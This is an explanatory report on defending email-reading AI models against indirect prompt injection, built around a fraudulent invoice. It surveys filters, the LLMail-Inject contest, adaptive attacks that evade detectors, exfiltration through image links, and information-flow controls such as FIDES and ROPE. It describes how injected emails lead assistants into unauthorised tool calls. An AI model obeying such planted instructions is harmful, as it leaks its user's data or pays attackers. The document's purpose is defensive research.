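The first part of the score rises as the average embedding of the chosen spans gets closer to the question. The second subtracts a penalty, scaled by α, if the spans cover different subjects. An instruction to write an advertisement, planted in an article about architecture, scores badly on both parts. The penalty reduces successful attacks. With Llama-3.1-70B, ranking spans by cosine similarity alone let 7.64% of attacks succeed, compared with 0.55% for MINE.

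| Control | Fixed attacks, without it | Fixed attacks, with it | Attack adapted to it | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reranker | 67.2% | 2.4% | 72.2% | Rose from 33.4% to 37.4% |
| MINE, short texts | 70.5% | 0.55% | 4.76% | Fell from 92.51% to 92.22% |
| MINE, long texts | 75.5% | 0.43% | 23.20% | Not reported |

The reranker's row comes from a different test, with a weaker model and harder questions, so it can't be compared directly with MINE's. The adapted attack on the reranker also used false answers instead of instructions, and the attackers had access to the reranker. Without that access, their texts still succeeded 63% of the time. For MINE, the adaptive attacker knew the whole method and its settings, and planted instructions that matched the document's topic. On long texts, this attack also reduced the accuracy of the answers to 65.13%.

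Both controls barely reduce answer quality when there is no attack, so they are attractive as an early layer of defense. But they select for relevance, and the false account number is highly relevant to Maria's question. Phan and colleagues distinguish injections that change the task from planted falsehoods, which are written to match the topic.

The MINE paper does not test the method on email, and some features of email would probably cause trouble. The paper warns that its way of cutting text into spans may fail on tables, which invoices often use for account numbers. If Maria makes a broad request, such as asking what she has to do this week, the genuine answers are scattered across unrelated subjects, and the penalty for scattered spans could remove some of them.

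## What content filters catch and miss

If the search returns the attacker's email, a content filter can still block it before the model reads it. The filter examines the text, so it can flag mail that has passed every sender check. When it flags an email, the software can leave the email out of the context, delete the suspicious part, or stop and ask Maria.

### Four kinds of filter

The simplest kind of filter removes text that Maria couldn't see, such as white letters on a white background or comments in the email's HTML. It can also delete character sequences that imitate the markers around the user's message. It is ordinary code that doesn't analyze what the text means. It could have helped against the campaigns that Sublime Security and Barracuda described, because both campaigns hid their instructions from human readers. But it has to run before a program converts the email to plain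 text and loses the formatting, and it doesn't stop an injection written in visible text.

A trained text classifier is a small language model that developers fine-tune on examples labelled as attacks or harmless. It gives each email a score between 0 and 1, and the software flags emails that score above a chosen threshold. Liu (2026) tested 15 of these classifiers in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. All but one had fewer than 600 million parameters, so running them on every message takes little compute. The classifiers normally receive only the email, not Maria's request. The EchoLeak email got past a Microsoft classifier of this kind.

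Removing markup can also reduce a classifier's false positives. When Liu stripped markup from harmless software documentation, the share that the classifier PIGuard wrongly flagged fell from 24.6% to 5.6%.

A developer can also use a language model as a judge, asking it whether an email contains an injection. The judge can use context, for instance to distinguish a request to Maria from a request to her assistant. However, each check requires a full run of a language model, and an attacker can try to mislead the judge as well as the assistant. The results also depend heavily on how the judging prompt is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave the same model four different judging prompts, and its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with 93% recall also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one test set, so it would be useless for filtering a mailbox.

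The fourth kind, a probe, looks inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long vector of numbers known as activations. TaskTracker, a probe from Microsoft researchers, compares the activations before and after the model has read the retrieved mail. A linear probe of this kind computes

score = σ(*w* · (*h*_after − *h*_before) + *b*)

where *h* is the activation vector, training sets *w* and *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If an email has changed the task the model is working on, the difference between the two vectors should show it, even if the wording looks innocent. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't read its activations. Fomin suggests running a smaller open model beside it and probing that one instead.

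### How the LLMail-Inject contest worked

LLMail-Inject, the public contest mentioned earlier, is the largest test of such filters on email. Abdelnabi and colleagues filled the simulated mailbox with invented messages and divided the contest into four levels.

| Level | User's request | Emails in the context | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the latest 2 emails | Attacker's email always included, in last place | Send a fixed word to a given address |
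| 2 | Summarise the latest 10 emails | Attacker's email always included, in the middle | Same |
| 3 | A question about a project | The 10 most relevant, if the search returns the attacker's | Same |
| 4 | A question about a budget | Same as level 3 | Send a profit figure from another email |

The organisers combined these levels with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and several defences: a text classifier, TaskTracker, an LLM judge, spotlighting, and all of them together. This produced 40 challenges. Contestants couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they learned after each submission whether the search had returned their email, whether a filter had flagged it, and whether the assistant had called the tool correctly.

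The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 621 people. The second ran in March and April 2025 and drew 90,916 submissions from another 218 people. It used only the first two levels, in 24 challenges. Before it began, the organisers strengthened the defences by updating the classifier and TaskTracker, rewriting the judge's prompt, removing special tokens from emails, and adding a blocklist of successful attacks from the first phase. To catch reworded copies, the blocklist software generated paraphrases of each known attack sentence and used their distances from the original to set the distance within which a new sentence would be blocked.

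The 839 contestants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 distinct prompts. Fewer than 1% of the submissions succeeded. In the first phase, about 180,000 emails reached the model's context without a filter flagging them, but only 7,200 of these made the assistant call the tool. In 3,000 cases, the call had both the correct address and the correct content.

Another 183,000 emails triggered a filter, and 34,000 of them (about 19%) would have made the assistant call the tool, compared with 4% of unflagged emails. Wording that gets past a filter tends to work less well on the model, so a filter can weaken even the attacks it misses.

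### What the filters caught

Abdelnabi and colleagues measured recall on emails that had made the assistant call the tool, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. They did not count every submission as an attack because some contestants had sent harmless text to test the defences.

| Filter | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
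| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifiers did worst, and they missed more than half of the second phase's attacks. Many of the emails they missed read like ordinary requests from a colleague and don't mention an AI, so a classifier that sees only the text has little evidence that they are attacks.

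The judge also took the most effort to beat. Teams that succeeded needed an average of 89 submissions to get past the text classifier, 159 for TaskTracker and 506 for the judge. The number of submissions varied widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. On level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried beat the classifier, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the judge. Only 17% beat all the defences together.

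### Stacked filters and false alarms

Stacked filters flag an email if any one of them does. Together, the older text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 caught 89.0% of the first-phase attacks, close to the 90.5% expected if their misses were independent. Adding TaskTracker on Phi-4 and the judge raised recall to 99.8%, which means the four filters missed about one attack in 500. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed fewer than one in 10,000, so some emails were hard for every kind of filter.

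Combining filters also increases false alarms. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the contest's filters on 1,000 real emails from the Enron archive, which are longer and messier than the invented ones. The text classifier flagged none, two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. Together, the filters flagged 10.0%, which the researchers consider too many for actual use. Compared with the judge alone, using all the filters reduced missed attacks from 0.6% to 0.2% but doubled the false alarms.

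In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. This result can't be credited to any one filter, because the organisers had changed many things at once and the phase was shorter than the first.

The contest's models are now old, so the researchers replayed its attacks on newer ones. They counted an attack as successful if it caused an unauthorised tool call, even if a filter would have caught the email. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On other benchmarks, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks using techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. Newer models evidently resist such emails better, but nobody had refined the new attacks against GPT-5.2.

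### Filters on unfamiliar text

A filter's recall on one collection of attacks is a poor guide to its recall on another. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) describes a detector trained on LLMail-Inject to predict which emails would get past the contest's defences. On a random split of the data, its F1 score was 0.82. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The score was only 0.46 when the detector was trained on the contest's first phase and tested on its second. The second test resembles a company's situation, because a company has to train its filter on past attacks to catch new ones.

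Liu found the same problem in published filters. He tested them on three benchmarks: BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, tables and code; AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking and travel tasks; and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. For each benchmark, he set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts. The last column instead gives false alarms at the filter's default threshold.

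| Filter | Recall on BIPIA | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | False alarms on AgentDojo, default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 29.5% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% | Not reported |

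PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, which explains why it ranked first there. The data also included most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those and 55.8% of the rest, so training on the sentences gave it no advantage when they appeared in a different kind of text. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks after training on documents and tool results with planted instructions, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA, the only one of the three benchmarks with a dedicated set of emails. The judge's results also show that the 99.4% in LLMail-Inject is specific to the model, prompt and attacks used there.

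Probes have the same weakness. Fomin trained them on 18 collections of text and measured how often a random attack scored higher than a random harmless text. The figure was 99.6% when the test texts came from the same collections as the training texts, and 91.2% when he held out each collection in turn. The probe caught 71.4% of the attacks in LLMail-Inject when that collection was held out, and wrongly flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails when those were held out. The activations also contained information about which collection a text came from, so a probe could score well partly by learning that text written like Enron emails was always harmless.

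False alarms are easier to reduce than missed attacks. Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA, and it flagged 65.2% of the texts in NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts with suspicious-looking words. Adding such prompts to its training data reduced this to 0.6% and lowered its F1 score on BIPIA only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. The improvement would probably be smaller on Maria's mail, because the added prompts and the test texts came from the same collection of only 339 texts.

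### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company receives a million emails, 100 of them attacks, and uses a filter with 68% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The recall is what the better text classifier achieved in the contest's first phase, and the false positive rate is the limit the organisers set. The filter catches 68 attacks and misses 32, but it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only about one in 736 flagged messages is an attack. Checking every flagged message for a minute each would take more than 800 hours.

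In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and π the share of messages that are attacks,

share of flags that are real attacks = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

When π is tiny, the false positive rate largely determines the result. The judge would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but, with a 5.0% false positive rate, would flag as many harmless messages as the first filter. The full stack would catch nearly all the attacks but flag 99,990 harmless messages. For half of the messages the first filter flags to be attacks, it could wrongly flag only about one in 14,700 harmless messages. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that treats a very low false positive rate as a primary requirement for this reason.

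The text classifier's false-alarm rate may be well below the 5% limit, since it flagged none of the 1,000 Enron emails. But with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million emails. A company would have to run the filter on tens of thousands of its own emails to find out whether the rate was low enough.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because a filter that never flagged anything would be right about 99.99% of these messages, while the filter in the example is right about 95% of them. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector with acceptable overall scores can still block too much legitimate text to be usable, interrupting people's work and reducing their trust in the detector.

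If the software leaves flagged messages out of the assistant's context, nobody has to review the flags, but false alarms can remove information the assistant needs. If Maria's question retrieves five harmless messages and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of losing at least one is about 23%. Liu measured this effect on AgentDojo, where PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results but would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks, because most tasks use several results. An invoice may also look more suspicious than a newsletter because it requests an action, payment. If the filter removed the supplier's invoice and missed the attacker's email, Maria's assistant would have only the false account number.

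### Repeated attempts

The formula from the first section, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also shows how quickly the chance of at least one attack getting past a filter grows with repeated emails. Here *p* is the chance that one attack gets past the filter and *n* is the number of different emails the attacker sends.

| Filter | *p* | 1 email | 10 emails | 100 emails | 500 emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier with 68% recall | 32% | 32% | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
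| LLM judge with 99.4% recall | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6% | 45% | 95% |

An email that gets past the filter still has to enter the model's context and influence the model, so an attack is less likely to succeed than to get past the filter. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is untrue in several ways.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds if each has an independent chance p. It overstates the risk when attempts are similar, because near copies of a failed email will probably fail too. It also overstates the risk when some assistants are more vulnerable than others. Suppose half of all assistants fall for 10% of attacks and the other half never do. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 64% chance that a randomly chosen assistant falls for at least one of 20 attacks. The true chance is 44%, because half of the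 assistants never fall for any.

VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached practically 100% long before the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

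The formula understates the risk when attackers learn from earlier attempts. An attacker who finds out which emails got through can write more like them, so *p* rises with each round. LLMail-Inject contestants took what succeeded in one challenge and reused it in the next.

### Attacks adapted to a filter

Nasr and colleagues automated this kind of learning. In their search attack, one language model proposes variations of an injection, the software scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Against filters, the score included the filter's confidence that the text was an attack. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

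PIGuard's better result may have come with more false alarms. In Liu's tests at default settings, it caught about 74% of fixed attacks on AgentDojo but flagged a fifth of the harmless results in the same test. Nasr and colleagues note that many successful injections looked like routine workplace instructions, and that a filter could not flag them without raising many more false alarms.

Some filters rely on a secret. MELON, for example, runs the assistant a second time with a different, harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction for that call probably came from the retrieved text. In tests, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the filter worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

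In a contest with more than 500 participants, people beat every defence in the study. Stacking filters did not stop the attacks either. This seems to conflict with the second phase of LLMail-Inject, where nobody beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini. The difference may be due to the attackers' resources. Nasr and colleagues' search received a numerical score after each attempt and could make small improvements, while LLMail-Inject contestants learned only whether a filter had flagged their email. Anyone can download an open filter such as PIGuard and see its scores, so a company that relies on one should assume attackers can practise against it.

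### The firewall study

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested a filter that rewrites text instead of flagging it. They placed two language models, which they call firewalls, between the assistant and its tools:

1. The assistant writes a tool call.
2. The first firewall, the Minimizer, removes private details that the user's task doesn't need.
3. The tool runs and returns a result, such as an email.
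4. The second firewall, the Sanitizer, receives the result and the user's request, and rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injection.
5. The assistant sees only the rewritten text.

The table shows their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained injection detector | 8.0% | 41.5% | 21.1% |
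| Minimizer | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both firewalls | 0.0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

The Sanitizer alone stopped every attack and left the assistant much more useful than the detector did. Adding the Minimizer only made the assistant less useful, because it sometimes removed details the task required. The Sanitizer also reduced attack success from 56.1% to zero on τ-bench and from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent, another public benchmark. On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell no lower than 16.3%, partly because that benchmark counts some harmless actions as successful attacks.

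Bhagwatkar and colleagues took these results mainly as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy, but they also found mistakes in the benchmarks. Some AgentDojo injections overwrote information the task needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the assistant failed even if it ignored the attack. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the assistant's selection and then counted their use as a successful attack. When the researchers let the assistant choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the assistant completes its work, so a filter that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

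They then built a harder test on AgentDojo's workplace-messaging tasks. The standard attacks never got past the Sanitizer. Injections disguised as harmless background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and an attacker model that knew the defence and had ten rounds to improve succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and delete injections, let through 75.5% in the same test. The Sanitizer was clearly stronger, but its record of zero successful attacks on the public benchmarks was a poor guide to how it would do against a determined attacker.

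As with paraphrasing, a language model that rewrites an invoice could change a digit in the account number, and the study didn't test for that. The Sanitizer also isn't designed to catch a false account number in an otherwise ordinary email.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of filters reply that a filter can be worth using without stopping every attacker. LLMail-Inject gives good evidence for this. Filters flagged 34,000 of the roughly 41,000 first-phase emails that made the assistant call the tool, and successful teams needed more than five times as many attempts against the judge as against the text classifier. In the test of Opus 4.6, attackers' success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters are easy to add and block some unsophisticated attacks.

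Much of the hostile mail reported so far is fairly crude, such as injections in hidden text, and a fraudster who sends the same message to thousands of companies can't adapt it to each company's filter. A cheap filter with few false alarms should stop some of that mail. How much it deters a more careful attacker depends on what each attempt costs. One winning LLMail-Inject team had a language model write variations of an email that already worked, and about one in every 10 to 15 got through. Software can make 500 attempts cheaply on a practice account, and a single fraudulent invoice can be worth far more than those attempts cost.

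## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Training, retrieval controls and filters make it less likely that an attacker's email will influence the model, but none rules it out, and the attacker can keep sending email. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on." A designer can therefore assume that an injection will eventually succeed and limit the damage it can do.

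The restrictions belong in ordinary code outside the model. The model can only request an action, and the code that receives the request can refuse it. An attacker's email may get the model to request that a contract be sent to a stranger, but its wording can't affect a check that compares the stranger's address with a list of approved recipients.

### Fewer tools

Least privilege is the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that answers Maria's questions needs to search and read her mail, but not to send or delete messages. If she also wants help with replies, the assistant can save drafts for her to send. Taking away the send tool also removes one part of the lethal trifecta.

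Removing a tool is more reliable than telling the model not to use it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes this approach in the company's own product, a connector that lets AI assistants work with a user's mail. The connector removes some tools and refuses some recipients because of where their addresses appeared.

Permissions can also change with each request. Tool Filter, a defence tested on AgentDojo, has a language model choose the tools a task needs before the assistant starts work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reduced successful injections against GPT-4o from 152 to 20. Tool Filter can't help when the attack uses the same tools as the task. If Maria asks for a reply to a supplier, the send tool has to stay available, and an injection can use it too.

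### Images and links in the answer

An assistant without a send tool can still leak data through its answers. If an answer includes an image from the web, the software displaying the answer requests the image from the address the model wrote. An injection can make the model put private text into that address, so the request sends the text to whoever runs the server, without Maria clicking anything. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if she clicks it.

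The display software can block this by refusing to load remote images, or by loading them only from approved servers. A list of approved servers works only if every server on it is safe, and EchoLeak got past controls of this kind. The software could also accept only links whose full address appeared in a retrieved message, so that the model can't add anything to them. The attacker's own link would still be accepted and might lead to a fraudulent login page, so removing all links from external mail is safer.

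### Extracting only the fields a task needs

To answer Maria's question about invoice 1042, the model needs an account number, not the rest of the email. Typed extraction passes on only the required values, each in a fixed format. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, do this in three steps:

1. When the assistant calls a tool, a language model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. An age, for example, should be between 0 and 120.
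2. The tool returns its result, and a language model extracts only the data that meet that description.
3. The assistant receives the extracted values and never sees the rest.

This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of an email, because the required value is then long free text. In such cases, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the software rejects the text or has the model delete the part that triggered the call.

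With both checks, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 1% of the time on average across three open models. For every 100 completed tasks, 0.2 to 1 attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 for Tool Filter. But the attacks came from three fixed templates, and the model doing the extraction reads the hostile text directly, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better.

In typed extraction, the answer's format limits how much information an attacker can get through. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice among *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, and an eight-digit account number carries about 27 bits, which is too little for an instruction to the model but enough for a false account number. Typed extraction would therefore remove the injection from Wednesday's email but still pass the false account number to Maria.

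### Whether users check what they approve

Many products ask the user before doing anything important. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat reads files on its own but needs approval for other actions, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Asking for approval protects users only if they refuse harmful requests, and recent studies suggest that they often don't.

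In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled their inbox, travel and spending. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. They most often approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have found helpful, but they still approved the other six 32% of the time.

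In another group, a model screened the actions first and correctly referred all seven to the users, who still approved 46.1% of them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports worse results for programmers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used the study to justify making that classifier the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. Nothing real was at stake in Yan's study either, and neither study involved an attacker's email.

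Habit is one likely reason people approve actions without checking them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Prompts may also give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. In 80 of the 290 reports, users had switched the prompts off.

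Better approval prompts may help. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a single action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved fewer unsafe actions when the screen restated their intent and showed the consequences, but the sample was too small to be sure the difference was real. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how 303 people respond to deception through an AI agent, recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy.

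A useful approval prompt would show Maria that the account number came from an external email on Wednesday and differs from the number on file. It would also show the phone number the company has on record for the supplier. A prompt that just asks her to "allow the payment tool" gives her nothing to check. She is more likely to read approval prompts if she rarely sees them.

### How labels follow data

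Information-flow control uses code to decide which actions the assistant may take without asking the user. The code labels every piece of data and updates the labels as the assistant works. Costa and colleagues use an integrity label, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the people allowed to read the data.

If the software produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the label of *z* combines theirs:

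ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into one that keeps the restrictions of both. T ⊔ U is U, so a summary of a trusted record and an untrusted email is untrusted. If Maria and Anna may read one document, and Maria and the supplier may read another, only Maria may read a summary of both. Everything a language model writes gets the combined label of its whole context, because the software can't tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

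Before each tool call, code compares the labels with a policy:

the call may run ⇔ ℓ(decision) ⊑ π and ℓ(*a*ᵢ) ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *a*ᵢ

Here π and πᵢ are the limits the policy sets for the tool and its arguments, and ⊑ means "no more restricted than". For a payment, the policy could require that both the decision to pay and the account number be trusted. For outgoing email, it could require that every recipient be allowed to read the contents. If the check fails, the software refuses the call or asks the user.

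The rule for outgoing email limits leaks even when an injection has taken over the model. The assistant can't send the attacker a contract that only Maria and the supplier may read. Maria may still want to send it to a new lawyer, so the policy can allow an exception when the decision to send it depends only on trusted data, such as her own request.

### Keeping the plan away from the mail

A serious drawback of simple labelling is that once the model reads an external email, its context is untrusted, and code will refuse every later action that requires a trusted decision. CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) and Microsoft's FIDES avoid this by using the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

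One language model, the planner, chooses the tool calls but doesn't see untrusted text. The software stores each untrusted email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name, which it can use as an argument in tool calls. A second, quarantined model has no tools. It reads the email and extracts or summarises what the task needs. The software stores this output in another variable, also labelled untrusted.

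CaMeL fixes the assistant's plan before any tools run. According to *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), it turns the user's request into a program and records the source of each value the program handles. A special interpreter runs the program and applies the policies. Kolluri and colleagues point out that the plan can't depend on anything the tools return. An attacker's email can therefore change the contents of a variable, such as a summary, but can't add a step that sends the summary elsewhere.

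FIDES lets the planner choose each step as it goes. It hides a result only if reading it would make the context more restricted, so the planner can still read trusted records. The planner can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a limited set, and a policy may treat a yes or no as safe enough to act on. The planner can open the variable to read the full text, but its context is then untrusted and later payments will fail the check.

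### Maria's payment

Suppose Maria's company gives her assistant a payment tool, and she tells it to pay invoice 1042. In a system like FIDES, the request would go as follows:

1. The planner reads Maria's request, which is trusted, and searches her mailbox. The software stores the supplier's email and the attacker's email in variables, because both bodies are untrusted.
2. The quarantined model extracts an account number from each. Both numbers have the right format, and both remain untrusted.
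3. The planner proposes a payment using one of the numbers. The decision to pay is trusted, because it came from Maria's request, but the account number isn't.
4. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the code refuses the payment.

The payment can still go ahead if code looks up the supplier in the company's register and finds that the account number there matches the one in the email. The code then pays using the register's copy. If the numbers don't match, or the supplier isn't in the register, the assistant can show Maria the number from the email, along with any number in the register, and ask whether to pay. Her approval should apply only to that payment to that account.

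| Account number | Label | Can the assistant pay it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the supplier's email | Untrusted | Not on the email's authority |
| In the attacker's email | Untrusted | Not on the email's authority |
| In the supplier register | Trusted | Yes |
| In an email, then approved by Maria | Trusted for this payment | Yes |

The real and false numbers have the same label, so the software doesn't need to tell them apart. The amount needs similar protection, such as a check against the purchase order, or an attacker could inflate the bill. The software must also use the company's own records to identify which supplier issued invoice 1042. Otherwise, an email could direct the payment to a different supplier in the register.

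### What a verified sender may change

Costa and colleagues note that a mail server can authenticate a sender's address with DMARC, so software could label the sender field as trusted. The body should stay untrusted, as all email bodies did in their tests.

A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who might have written a piece of data. When the software combines two pieces, it merges the lists. Write *W* for the possible writers of a value and *P* for the people whom the company allows to set a particular field. Then

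the value may fill the field ⇔ *W* ⊆ *P*

A DMARC pass may narrow *W* from "anyone" to "someone using supplier.example". If the company lets that supplier set delivery dates, the assistant can then use the supplier's email to update a date. The pass must not add the supplier to *P*, because only the company can decide what the supplier may change. For bank details, *P* might contain only Maria and the staff who maintain the register. An attempt to submit a false account number from the supplier's compromised mailbox would then fail, even though the message passes every sender check.

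When Anna forwards the attacker's email, the software must still include an unknown outsider in the label on the quoted part. If the label lists only Anna, the attacker can set every field she can.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful injections and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had scored wrongly.

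| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text stopped most of the attacks, and the policy checks stopped the rest. But the average share of tasks completed across the four groups fell from 84% to 50%, partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

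CaMeL's published results are similar. Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote a task completion rate of 53.6% and no successful attacks, also with GPT-4o. Their own defense, Sanitizer, also stopped every attack and completed more tasks, but attacks got past it in their harder test. The results for CaMeL and FIDES are better evidence of security because both rely on checks in code, which an attacker can't defeat by rewording an email. Those checks work only if the labels and policies are right.

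Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons exaggerate the drawback, since a careful company would make an ordinary agent ask before every consequential action. They counted the approvals each agent needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed with the model o3-mini. The ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. Without any approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner information about the policies so that it can plan around them.

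### Rules that depend on the request

Most of these systems treat a source the same way in every task. Ma and colleagues designed ROPE, published in August 2026, to take account of the user's request. It accepts values from three origins: the user's request and identity, an authenticated source that the user named in the request, and protected fields in the user's own records. A genuine signed advertisement would not qualify, because the user never asked the assistant to rely on it.

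ROPE works as follows:

1. Before deployment, developers list the tools that can change something and the arguments that could cause harm, such as the payee. Each argument gets a default rule.
2. For each request, a language model reads only trusted input and adjusts the rules. If Maria names a sender, for example, it may allow a value from that sender's email.
3. As the assistant works, software records the authenticated origin of everything it reads.
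4. Before an action, code checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source that its rule accepts. No language model takes part in this check.

The planner can read the mail and change its plan, which helps on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require new steps along the way. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3% and completed 36.7% of the tasks, compared with 46.7% for an agent without a defence. DRIFT, the best of the rival defences, infers a plan from the request and completed 18.3%, while CaMeL completed none.

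Attacks adapted to ROPE did hardly any better. Adapted attacks on DRIFT raised its attack success rate from 7.1% to 28.5% with one model.

These results relied on a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to adjust the rules. With cheaper models in that role, up to 5.8% of attacks succeeded, because those models loosened the rules too often. When the researchers allowed the cheaper models only to tighten the defaults, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

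One of ROPE's failures closely resembles Maria's case. A user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. There was no attack, but ROPE refused the payment because an attacker could have written the number. Ninety-six attack-free tasks failed after ROPE refused an action, 83 of them for this kind of reason. A supplier register would solve the problem for Maria if ROPE treated it as a protected record.

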